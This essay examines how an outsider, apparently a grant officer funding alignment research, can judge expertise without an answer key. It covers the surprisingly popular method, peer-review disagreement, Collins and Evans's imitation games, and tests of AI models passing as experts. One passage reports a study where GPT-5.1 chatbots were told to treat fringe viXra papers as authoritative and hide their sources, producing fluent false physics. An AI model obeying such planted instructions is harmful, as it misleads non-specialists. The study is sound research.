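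The surprisingly popular method did best among people who knew the subject well, but the differences are small, amounting to two and a half games among the football experts. In *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi corrected a coding error in their own football study. The correction lowered the method's score from 174 games to 170 out of 256, roughly level with a majority vote. Rutchick and colleagues also identified their experts with a quiz, which needs an answer key, and self-rated knowledge did not work as a substitute.

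The surprisingly popular method mainly picks answers, but predictions about others can also help to rate people. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked people how likely a statement was to be true and what probability others would give on average. They then weighted each person by the gap between the two:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{|\text{own probability} - \text{predicted average}|}{\text{sum of these gaps over all respondents}}$$

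One method gives more weight to people whose forecasts are further from the average they expect others to give, on the assumption that they probably know something the others don't. Someone who says 90% and expects an average of 50% gets four times the weight of someone who says 60% and expects the same average. On 500 statements from school science, the weighted forecasts scored about six points higher on a 100-point scale than a simple average, when both were adjusted for excessive caution in the same way.

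This would be risky on a question about AI alignment, because a person who is certain of an eccentric theory and knows that nobody else believes it would get a very large weight. Martinie and colleagues rule out such a person by assuming that everyone starts from the same beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have received, but rival schools differ in more than their evidence.

Predictions about other people's answers can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the right answer. If 60% of alignment researchers thought that interpretability would help with superintelligence, but they expected 70% to think so, the surprisingly popular answer would be that it won't help. The gap might exist because the sceptics know something, or equally because interpretability researchers publish more, so everyone overestimates how many people share their optimism. Respondents who understood the method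 could also make their favourite answer win by predicting that few people would choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by rewarding accurate predictions. The officer could score these even if she never learned the right answer.

### How far reviewers agree in practice

These methods need judges who agree at least somewhat, and reviewers of machine-learning research often don't. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%, and the organisers estimated that running the process again would replace about half of the accepted papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the reviewers did better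 than chance, but whether a given paper was accepted still depended heavily on luck.

Studies from 2026 have found similar disagreement over research proposals, which are closer to what the officer has to judge. In Liu and colleagues' test of their system for proposing solutions to research problems, two human experts scored 50 proposals. Their scores had a correlation of 0.56, so one expert's scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and Liu and colleagues consider them a reasonable proxy for experts. But an average is easier to match than one person's scores, because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. A third expert whose scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each of the others' would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, so the AI judges were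 probably a little worse than another expert would be.

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked three graduate students with reviewing experience to compare pairs of proposals, one from an AI model and one based on a published paper, and to pick the better one or call a tie. All three agreed in only 5 to 12% of cases, depending on whether they were judging soundness, excitement or overall quality. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed 11% of the time. When they compared the same model's proposals with those of a weaker system, all three agreed in 26.7 to 31.7% of cases. Experts can apparently recognise a large difference in quality, but the officer is choosing between two good applicants, who may differ only slightly.

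In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) report somewhat better agreement on 70 proposals by student teams. Individual reviewers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the panel's average, and a reviewer's top proposal matched the panel's for 70% of the research questions. These figures probably overstate agreement a little, because the panel's average seems to include the reviewer's own scores and each question had only three or four proposals.

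In their AI results, whether GPT-4.1 did better than an individual reviewer depended on the measure. On a five-point scale, its scores were closer to the panel's average, with a typical error of 0.48 compared with 0.57 for the reviewer. But it matched the panel's ranking of the proposals less well, with a correlation of 0.42. A judge who gives every proposal a middling score can stay close to the average without being able to tell good proposals from bad ones. GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to proposals that students had written with AI help, by an average of 0.13 points, while the human panel scored them the same as the rest.

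Asking reviewers to write down their standards may not help much. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a language model to reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about her background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine, and by 13 percentage points for one. Perhaps the experts could not fully describe how they judged. But the model was small, and the experts explained their criteria only after scoring, so they may have described what they thought they ought to have done.

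None of these proposals was specifically about alignment. Most came from ordinary machine learning, where researchers can test a new method on shared benchmarks, so agreement between alignment schools could easily be lower. The CaML panel's results hint at this, since its members' answers about interpretability tools and deceptive AIs were spread almost as widely as random answers would have been.

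The officer could measure agreement herself. She might ask six researchers from each school to score the same 20 papers, score a few of them again some months later, and predict each other's scores. She should ask separately about the quality of the work and how much it helps with alignment. If the schools agreed about quality but not about helpfulness, she could put more trust in their quality scores and would know that the dispute was about what helps with alignment. If researchers agreed closely with others in their own school but not with those in other schools, that would suggest each school has its own standard.

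### What agreement needs before it points to truth

Judges who are consistent and agree with each other must have something in common, which may be skill or a standard they all learned from the same teachers. To tell which it is, the officer needs some questions whose answers she knows, mixed in with the rest so that the judges can't recognise them.

A few such questions can provide strong evidence. If Priya, Quentin and Rosa had all been right about a single paper that the officer knew to be sound, that would have been over a hundred times more likely if they were good judges than if the mirror solution were true. The officer would need more known papers to decide which school shares mistakes. Out of 40 known papers, Ines should judge about 28 correctly if she and Jonas share mistakes, and about 38 if Leo and Mira do.

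The questions with known answers must also be able to reveal a shared mistake. Finding errors planted in proofs or code would test only skills that both schools value, and nobody can yet give the officer 40 questions about superintelligence with known answers.

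## Talking like an expert and working like one

Specialists often think they can tell from a conversation, without an answer key, whether a stranger knows their field. The grant officer could therefore let researchers question her applicants and see who convinces them. But some people can talk about the work very well without being able to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work and add to it.

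### Learning a field by talking

People acquire contributory expertise by working alongside practitioners, as a doctoral student does in a laboratory. Interactional expertise can come from conversation alone, though it usually takes years. Collins and Evans don't think reading is a substitute, because specialists know a great deal that they never write down.

Harry Collins based the idea partly on his own experience. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he spent much of his time with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as two stars merging. He went to nearly all their conferences and learned to discuss the physics fluently, although he could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

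In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the detector, which the large version would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, though he dismissed this as a merely technical problem. Collins was drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he still had to see which question to ask. He did not think this entitled him to a say in the design, since Barish had to act on the answer and take responsibility for it.

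Peer reviewers and specialist journalists also rely on interactional expertise, according to *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006). So do managers of large technical projects, who have to choose between technologies they could not build themselves. Practitioners need it too, because each has mastered only one or two of their field's many skills. Someone who designs mirror suspensions for a detector has to coordinate with the people who analyse its data, and does this mostly by talking to them. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Collins concludes that he was not much worse off than a new physicist, who would learn to do one job that Collins could not, but would also depend on conversation to understand all the others.

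Collins and Evans place both abilities in their periodic table of expertises. One row lists five kinds of specialist knowledge. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of their book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes them roughly as follows.

| Specialist knowledge | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Facts of the kind that come up in pub quizzes |
| Popular understanding | Serious journalism and popular books |
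| Primary source knowledge | Research papers |
| Interactional expertise | Long contact with specialists |
| Contributory expertise | Doing the work among specialists |

Someone with a good general education can get as far as primary source knowledge on their own. The grant officer could do so in a few months by reading enough alignment papers, but she might then overestimate how much she understood.

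Another row covers ways of judging experts from outside, including credentials and track records. Collins considers these less important than general social knowledge, such as knowing to ask astronomers, not astrologers, about the stars. Social knowledge helps when society has already settled which group to trust, but both of the grant officer's applicants belong to the trusted group.

### How the imitation game works

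Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with an imitation game. They took the idea from Alan Turing, who had adapted a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. In their version, a questioner sends the same written questions to two hidden people. One is a practitioner from the questioner's own group, who answers naturally. The other is an imitator, an outsider who pretends to belong. The questioner usually asks six to eight questions in about an hour, then guesses who is who, says how confident they are and gives a reason. Researchers can also send the finished exchange to other members of the group to judge.

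The results of many guesses give an identification ratio:

$$\text{identification ratio} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all guesses, including "don't know"}}$$

In *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017) subtract the number of wrong guesses from the number of right ones, divide by the number of judges, and subtract the result from 1 to get a pass rate. If 11 of 20 judges guess right, 5 guess wrong and 4 cannot decide, the ratio is 6/20, or 0.3, and the pass rate is 70%. If right and wrong guesses are equally common, the judges do no better than chance and the pass rate is 100%. The formula treats a "don't know" as half a right guess and half a wrong one, so cautious judges make an imitator look better than she is if most of the guesses they withheld would have been right.

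In the 2006 experiments, judges with normal colour vision could not tell colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally from people who really did, but people with normal colour vision could not pass as colour-blind. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note by hearing it, could also pass as people without it, but not the reverse. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's explanation that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives immersed in the language of people who see colour. Most people who see colour seldom hear colour-blind people discuss their experience. A later game with blind and sighted players had the same pattern. Collins and colleagues reported a success rate of 86% for blind players passing as sighted and 13% for sighted players passing as blind.

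Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had worked on the 2006 experiments, and his colleague Lima later argued that the results also depend on how well the judges ask questions. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly think they read traffic lights only by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and wait for the imitator to make this mistake. People who see colour normally have less idea of what outsiders get wrong about them, so they ask easier questions. In *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), Collins and Evans accept that the judge and the practitioner both affect the outcome. They reply that the colour-blind imitators still had to give convincing answers, and must have learned how from conversation.

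A separate team removed this difference between judges by choosing the question for them. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people how they would cross a street. Each person answered once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. Judges then read the answers one at a time and decided whether each was genuine, which let the researchers separate a judge's ability to spot imitators from a general tendency to suspect everyone. Arsal and colleagues also concluded that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by immersion, though 16 people describing one everyday task is a small basis for conclusions about research.

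### A sociologist among physicists

The best-known game tested Collins himself. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to him and to a second physicist in the field. One question was whether two kinds of detector would go on vibrating after a burst of waves had passed. Nine more physicists read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not decide which set was his, and two took him for the physicist, so the identification ratio was −2/9 and the pass rate about 122%.

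All nine judges read the same exchange, so the result compares one sociologist with one physicist on one set of questions. The rules also helped the sociologist. The questioner could not ask about mathematics or personal history, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans defend these limits as a way of testing his grasp of the subject, and they are probably right, but the officer should not conclude that he could have passed as a physicist in an unrestricted conversation over lunch.

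By 2015 Collins had been going to about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes a second game with eight new questions. This time three physicists in the field answered, along with Collins, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. The table gives the average totals.

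| Markers | Physicists in the field | Collins | Other physicists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicists in the field | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two physicists from another university | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two ordinary social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The field's own physicists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above everyone else. The ordinary social scientists gave all four groups about the same marks, with Collins slightly ahead. The test's accuracy therefore depends on its judges. If the grant officer marked her applicants' answers herself, she would probably do about as well as the ordinary social scientists.

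A degree in physics did not guarantee good marking either. One of the two physicists from another university gave the field's physicists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other gave every group between 17 and 19. The social scientists who knew Collins's work did better than that, although social scientists with the same background had scored only 17 when they answered the questions. This is slight evidence for Levy's concession that choosing between answers takes less expertise than producing them. But with two markers in a group, one unusual person can change the result.

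Collins's marks also show how interactional expertise fades. He marked the physicists down on a question about why a future detector should go underground, because he thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been the accepted view when he was closest to the field, but physicists had since found that the air mattered little and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins discovered his mistake only after asking many people. Alignment research changes quickly, so someone who knew the field well five years ago may now be a poor judge of an applicant's answers without realising it.

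### Knowing whom to ignore

Collins found it harder to keep up with the people than with the physics. In the first two days after LIGO recorded a promising signal in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from 45 physicists. He knew only about 20 of them, and estimates that a few years earlier he would have known 40. When he told one scientist that he found an argument very weird, the scientist agreed but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know that person, so he could not tell how seriously to take the argument.

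Collins and his colleague Martin Weinel call this kind of knowledge domain-specific discrimination, and define it as the "non-technical" expertise that technical experts use to judge one another. Their usual example is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a physicist whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had been rejected by most of the field. The paper reported a correlation between those detections and gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from space. To an outsider it might have looked like a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Collins asked physicists in the field about it and found that none of them had read it. In 2015 he and his colleagues found that the paper would still have passed arXiv's automated screening easily.

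Anyone who learned the subject from journals would have missed this, because nobody had bothered to publish a reply. Collins and Evans think the same problem misled parents who believed that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The parents had much at stake and some read a lot, but they didn't know the specialists, so they couldn't tell which papers the specialists disregarded.

Domain-specific discrimination saves time, since no one can read everything. But the physicists judged Weber rather than his paper, so their silence was only as reliable as their opinion of him. If a field had unfairly written off a good researcher, its members would also leave his papers unread, and so would a sociologist who had learned to talk like them.

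### Objections to the distinction

Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction useful but complains of "substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness" in how Collins and Evans define it. In 2002, Collins and Evans defined interactional expertise as enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological analysis. They later proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, that someone could in principle become so fluent that no test involving language alone would distinguish her from a practitioner. Many people could meet the 2002 definition without coming anywhere near this standard.

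Collins and Evans reply that they wrote the early definition to persuade fellow sociologists to take expertise seriously. They deny that everyone with interactional expertise must be able to pass an imitation game, which could be an impossibly high standard. Instead they suggest asking how long a person has spent among the specialists, whether she knows which publications they find credible, and whether she could pass an imaginary game under ideal conditions. They call the imaginary game "very much a second-best", and it is even weaker when people have to judge themselves. As Collins and Evans point out, campaigners against vaccines often believe they understand the science when they don't. Goddiksen's complaint about vagueness therefore still has some force, though the officer could at least check how long a person has spent among the specialists.

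Physics World also objects that banning mathematical questions removed something central to the job, and quotes an experimental gravitational-wave physicist who considered mathematics central to his. Collins answers that mathematics is essential to physics as a whole but not to every physicist. Physics World also argues that a physicist from a neighbouring field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who had passed the game, because the physicist has experience handling data and instruments.

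The 2015 game partly supports each side. The astronomers and astrophysicists knew less about the field than Collins did, even though they worked alongside its members. But the one who did best had learned about it partly by reading papers for review and policy committees. If those committees found such a person useful, reviewers may need less interactional expertise than Collins claims and be able to rely on general scientific skill. Physics World's argument is strongest on finding mistakes in calculations, which the game did not test.

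The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed with Collins more fundamentally. He held that people understand a practice through their bodies, by taking part in it, and that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. A critic of Dreyfus pointed to the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Madeleine, who was blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus's ally Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, and could build on her experience of it.

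Collins answers that if so little bodily experience is enough, Madeleine must have learned the rest from conversation. He argues that some members of a group must play tennis for the group to have a language of tennis, but a member who has never held a racket can learn from them what the game involves. He has since conceded that a disability from birth may affect how the brain develops, so someone born with one might be unable to understand some aspects of tennis.

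The strong interactional hypothesis is hard to test. If someone fails an imitation game, its defenders can say that she had not spent enough time talking to practitioners, and if she passes, its critics can say that she had some practical experience after all. Collins and Evans acknowledge both difficulties. The grant officer can leave the hypothesis unsettled, because she needs to know only whether some people can talk convincingly about work they cannot do, and Collins's own results suggest that they can. (AI systems, which have learned from enormous amounts of specialists' writing, are an obvious further case.)

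### When schools dispute what a contribution is

Everyone in gravitational-wave physics agreed that a quieter detector was a contribution, but the officer's applicants don't agree on what counts as one. The theorist would grant that his rival has contributory expertise in machine learning but say that she has only learned to talk about alignment, and she would say much the same about him.

Collins avoids this dispute by defining expertise differently from Goldman. For Goldman, an expert must have a good number of true beliefs, but Collins says a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy. On his account, each applicant is a contributory expert in the work of their own school. An imitation game can confirm that someone has mastered a school's way of thinking, but not that the school's beliefs are true, since an astrologer could pass one too.

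Judges from different schools may also pass different people. Suppose the interpretability researcher plays the imitator in a game about alignment in general. Ten judges from her own school split evenly, for an identification ratio of 0, while nine of ten theorists correctly identify her as the imitator, for a ratio of 0.8. If the officer combined the twenty guesses, she would get a ratio of 0.4 and a pass rate of 60%, which matches neither school's judgment. The officer would also have to choose a genuine alignment researcher to compare the applicant with, and the schools might not agree on who that should be.

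The 2015 marks are easy to interpret only because everyone already accepts that gravitational-wave physicists are the experts on gravitational waves. When two social scientists failed to tell the groups apart, Collins could blame the markers. If theorists marked the interpretability researchers' answers low and the interpretability researchers marked them high, each school could say the other's markers didn't know enough.

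The officer would learn more by having each applicant try to pass as a member of the other's school, with members of that school as judges. The judges would not know whose answers they were reading, so this would be a better test than asking each applicant to explain the other's position. If both passed, she could rule out misunderstanding as the reason they disagree. If only the theorist passed, he would not necessarily be the better researcher. Blind people pass as sighted because they hear sighted people talk all the time. Theorists will likewise learn to talk like interpretability researchers if those researchers dominate the conferences, whether or not the theorists are right.

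She could also try to acquire interactional expertise herself, or hire someone who has it. Where that person acquired it would matter a great deal. Someone who had spent five years among theorists would have learned which papers theorists never read, and might have stopped reading them too. It would help if the person had spent years in both schools, because they would know which papers each school doesn't read and could ask its members to read a few and explain what is wrong with them.

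## What an AI shows by passing as an expert

Collins spent years among physicists before he could pass as one. A language model can answer technical questions in seconds, having learned from an enormous amount of physicists' writing without spending any time among them. Suppose the grant officer receives an application from an AI system, and her reviewers cannot tell its answers from an alignment researcher's. She needs to know how much she can infer from this about the system's expertise.

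### From Dennett's imitator to newer models

An early experiment used GPT-3, a language model that is now obsolete. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, gave it extra training on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. Participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to get at least 80% right, but the 25 who took part averaged 51%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well, at 48%, while people who had mostly never heard of Dennett did hardly better than chance.

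Some of the experts' mistakes were partly Dennett's fault. On the question of whether we could build a robot with beliefs, only five experts chose his answer, while 11 chose an answer from the model that mentioned real robots at MIT. Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with his early work, and he said afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence. Some of the experts' successes had little to do with philosophy, because Dennett called two fellow philosophers "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used their surnames.

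The 51% also understates the experts' ability, because they faced four imitations at once. Each machine answer attracted only about 12% of the choices on average. With one imitation instead of four, and the same preferences, the experts would have picked Dennett roughly 80% of the time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that this was not a Turing test, since the answers were under 150 words long and nobody could ask a follow-up question. They assume that experts would have detected the model in a proper conversation.

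Later models have done much better at philosophy. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students in 2023 and asked them each year to rate anonymous answers on a five-point scale. Philosophy professors wrote some of the answers, and an OpenAI model wrote the rest.

| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
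|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model scored higher even on originality, 3.8 to 3.6. Yet in interviews that year, the raters mostly denied that AI could think philosophically. One had attacked a model's argument about free will by deriving an absurd conclusion from it. He complained that the model only repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. He may have found a weakness that doesn't show in single answers, but he knew he was talking to a machine, which may have affected his judgement. The professors also had little reason to try hard, since the study paid participants 40 yuan a year (about $6).

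*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four physicists judged 32 one-page research plans, 24 of them written by AI models from mid-2025. The physicists correctly identified the origin of 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. They were suspicious of plans that looked "too clean", and took odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" as a sign of a human author. But their average scores were almost the same, 3.51 for the AI plans and 3.52 for the human ones. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified the origin of all 32 plans and scored the AI plans about a point higher.

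An AI can therefore be easy to recognise without being worse than the people it imitates. It might fail every imitation game because it writes too neatly, and still know more than the judges. The officer would learn more from blind marks for quality than from guesses about who wrote what.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies from other fields in which running coaches, spine surgeons and psychologists also often could not tell AI text from a colleague's, though some of these studies had fewer than ten judges. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with alignment researchers as the judges. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the judge was an AI. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 that it was "an alignment research expert" and had it grade another model's plans for alignment experiments, which assumes the expertise that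 the officer wants to test.

### What specialists say but do not write down

Collins doubts that today's models can learn a field as he did. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, *Synthese*, 2026) argues that new scientific knowledge begins as talk within small groups of specialists, who write it down only later, if at all. Models learn from the written record, so on this view they are reliable about settled science but unreliable about new research.

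One of their examples is a type of laser that many scientists once tried to build from circuit diagrams. Its heavy capacitor seemed to belong on the bench, but a laser built that way did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, though a builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked. A model that had read only the diagrams would have given bad advice about where to put the capacitor.

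Specialists also learn through conversation which work to ignore. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them praised its professional style, but they all declined to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and the paper looked to them like a typical "cranky" attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might pick up similar signs from written sources, but they object that a purely statistical test of relevance would rule out every radical new idea. The physicists' reasons carry some of the same risk, and one of them acknowledged the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein".

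At least some unwritten knowledge can be recovered from text. In *Grading the Unspoken*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to explain 12 results in quantum field theory and string theory whose usual explanations leave out steps that experts consider obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the missing steps for 11 of the 12, GPT-5.2 for seven, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for one. The test was small, but it suggests that better models can work out much of what specialists do not bother to write. It did not examine whether they can also work out whom specialists trust, which may not follow from anything in physics.

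### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested their view with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two goats. The host opens one of the boxes she didn't pick to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She should accept, because switching wins the car two times out of three.

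In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the boxes had glass doors, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT still recommended switching. A year or so later, models were getting this version right. Collins and Thorne think this was because the models had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

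So in April 2025 Collins and Thorne wrote a new version, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models on their panel advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. They also received 14 human replies and used ten. All ten raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car, and several worked out that the contestant should therefore keep her original box.

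The contrast is probably exaggerated. Collins and Thorne had explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human participants, so the apocalypse stood out as the only new detail. The models were given only the new question. One of the four discarded replies was just "yes", which agreed with the models. A person could also reasonably assume that the aim of a Monty Hall game is still to win the car.

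Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the puzzle differently "in a year or two", once people had written about it. But someone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same improvement, so the puzzle is a poor long-term test of their theory. Only a new puzzle can distinguish between the two explanations, and Collins had already tried one in which nobody could see through the doors, but each goat had left droppings outside its box. ChatGPT gave the right answer, although probably nobody had published that version, and Collins and Thorne concede that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

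Collins and Thorne nevertheless conclude that models fail as soon as people ask kinds of questions that nobody has written about. This is too strong, since AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics whose solutions nobody had written down. They do allow that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on the rules that progress takes only time and resources. Proofs have fixed rules, but it would be odd to deny that creativity helped solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

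The evidence better supports a narrower version of their claim, which is that models may write well about new research but be worse at finding approaches that will work. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were machine-learning papers from 2026, and half were proposals AI models had written from the earlier literature. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. However, the comparison included only human ideas that had become papers, and most of the six models were small or older, so the strongest models might do better.

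In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that AI agents found better remedies for known alignment faults than experienced safety researchers had proposed. But the comparison relied on benchmarks, and the human researchers had no chance to refine their ideas.

### A chatbot that trusts the wrong papers

A second study shows how little a non-specialist can learn from fluency. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues built two chatbots in November 2025 using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The researchers gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. They told it to treat these papers as authoritative, not to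 compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead a reader back to viXra. They did not retrain the model, and choosing each set of papers took about ten hours.

Two physicists scored the answers to 11 questions, each out of ten. They gave the modified chatbots between 0 and 2, and the unmodified GPT-5.1 between 6 and 10. In one answer, a modified chatbot claimed that several exact formulas, some involving the golden ratio, give the fine structure constant. Physicists know of no such formula. The non-physicists on the team said they could not have told the good answers from the bad without help. That is easy to believe for the fine structure constant, but surprising for gravitational waves, which Collins had followed for 45 years.

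The experiment shows that someone who controls a chatbot's instructions can greatly change the quality of its answers without making it sound less expert. It does not show that GPT-5.1 cannot recognise fringe science, because the chatbots were following the researchers' instructions, and a physicist with the same instructions could have written equally misleading answers. To test whether the model can recognise fringe science, the researchers could have mixed the viXra papers with ordinary ones and asked the unmodified model to sort them.

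They also asked a panel of models to write a paper on a supposed discovery by LIGO of a black hole with 1,000 times the Sun's mass circling a neutron star with ten times the Sun's mass. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about two and a half Suns. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole, because its signal would be too low in frequency. Some models might have found the errors if asked to check the facts instead of writing a paper, but a good colleague would have objected without being asked.

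### Why fluency means less in a model

When a stranger talks about gravitational waves as Collins does, physicists can infer that he has spent years among them. Suppose 60% of people with five years in a field can talk about it convincingly, compared with 1% of people who have only read about it. Convincing talk then raises the odds that someone has spent those years in the field, rather than only read about it, by a factor of 60. It is also indirect evidence that the person knows other things those years usually teach, such as which results nobody trusts and which methods fail in practice.

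This inference does not work for a language model, because it has learned to talk from the field's texts and may or may not have picked up the judgement that normally comes with the talk. If models with good and poor judgement are equally fluent, the likelihood ratio of fluency is 1, and hearing a model talk well should not change the officer's opinion of its judgement. She would have to test the judgement separately. She should not assume it is missing, since a model may have acquired it in another way, as the string-theory results suggest.

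What an AI shows by passing as an expert depends on who judges it and what they ask. If the judges are outsiders like the officer, passing shows only fluency. If specialists question a model at length about problems its training data did not cover and still cannot fault it, the model has interactional expertise in the sense that matters to her, however it was acquired. The model could lose that expertise as the field changes, unless it keeps learning.

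Contributory expertise is harder to show by answering questions, at least in gravitational-wave physics, where the work includes making the detector quieter. In conceptual alignment research, answering questions is closer to doing the work, because much of the work consists of arguments. A model that gave a sound new answer to an unpublished problem would already have made a contribution, but recognizing it would require researchers to agree that the answer was sound.

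### The case for taking a pass seriously

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro objects when people admit that a machine performs well and then dismiss its performance as imitation. He compares this with how eighteenth-century readers received the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, and with scientists' reluctance to credit animals with intelligence. For example, bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a ball to a target later rolled whichever ball was closest, instead of copying exactly what they had seen. Sceptics still put such behaviour down to reflexes.

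Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds. The test must be one that somebody could run, it must count equally for a person or an animal, and the sceptic must accept the result. Collins and Thorne partly meet this demand. Their claim that models fail on undiscussed questions is testable, and the mathematical results count against it. But Collins and Thorne also said in advance that models would solve their puzzle and that this would not show better reasoning. That is reasonable if the answers have leaked, but they would then have to give full credit for success on questions whose answers had not leaked.

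We seem to have evidence of understanding beyond answers under expert questioning, even if it's mostly true that nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. The officer knows where her human applicants trained and whom they worked with, which helps her interpret their answers. She lacks that history for an AI, but researchers can examine the model's internal workings or put the same question to a thousand copies. A stronger version of Gilestro's position would treat answers as the only evidence, but Gilestro himself counts evidence from inside models alongside their behaviour.

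He is also writing about intelligence, while the officer is asking about expertise. Even months of successful answers to one school's questions would not show her that the school was right, just as successful answers to astrologers' questions would not show that astrology was right.

### Designing a test for alignment

A useful test would start with problems that alignment researchers have discussed but not published. Each school could supply several, along with a sealed note of what its members had learned, including failed approaches. The officer could use each problem only once, because it might then enter a later model's training data. She could also include a few questions with false premises, like the one about the neutron star, to see whether the AI objected.

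An interpretability researcher, a theorist, a well-read outsider and the AI would answer the same questions. An editor would rewrite the answers in the same style and at the same length, so that the judges could not recognise the AI by its neatness or be swayed by the number of claims it made. The judges would mark the quality of every answer before guessing who wrote it.

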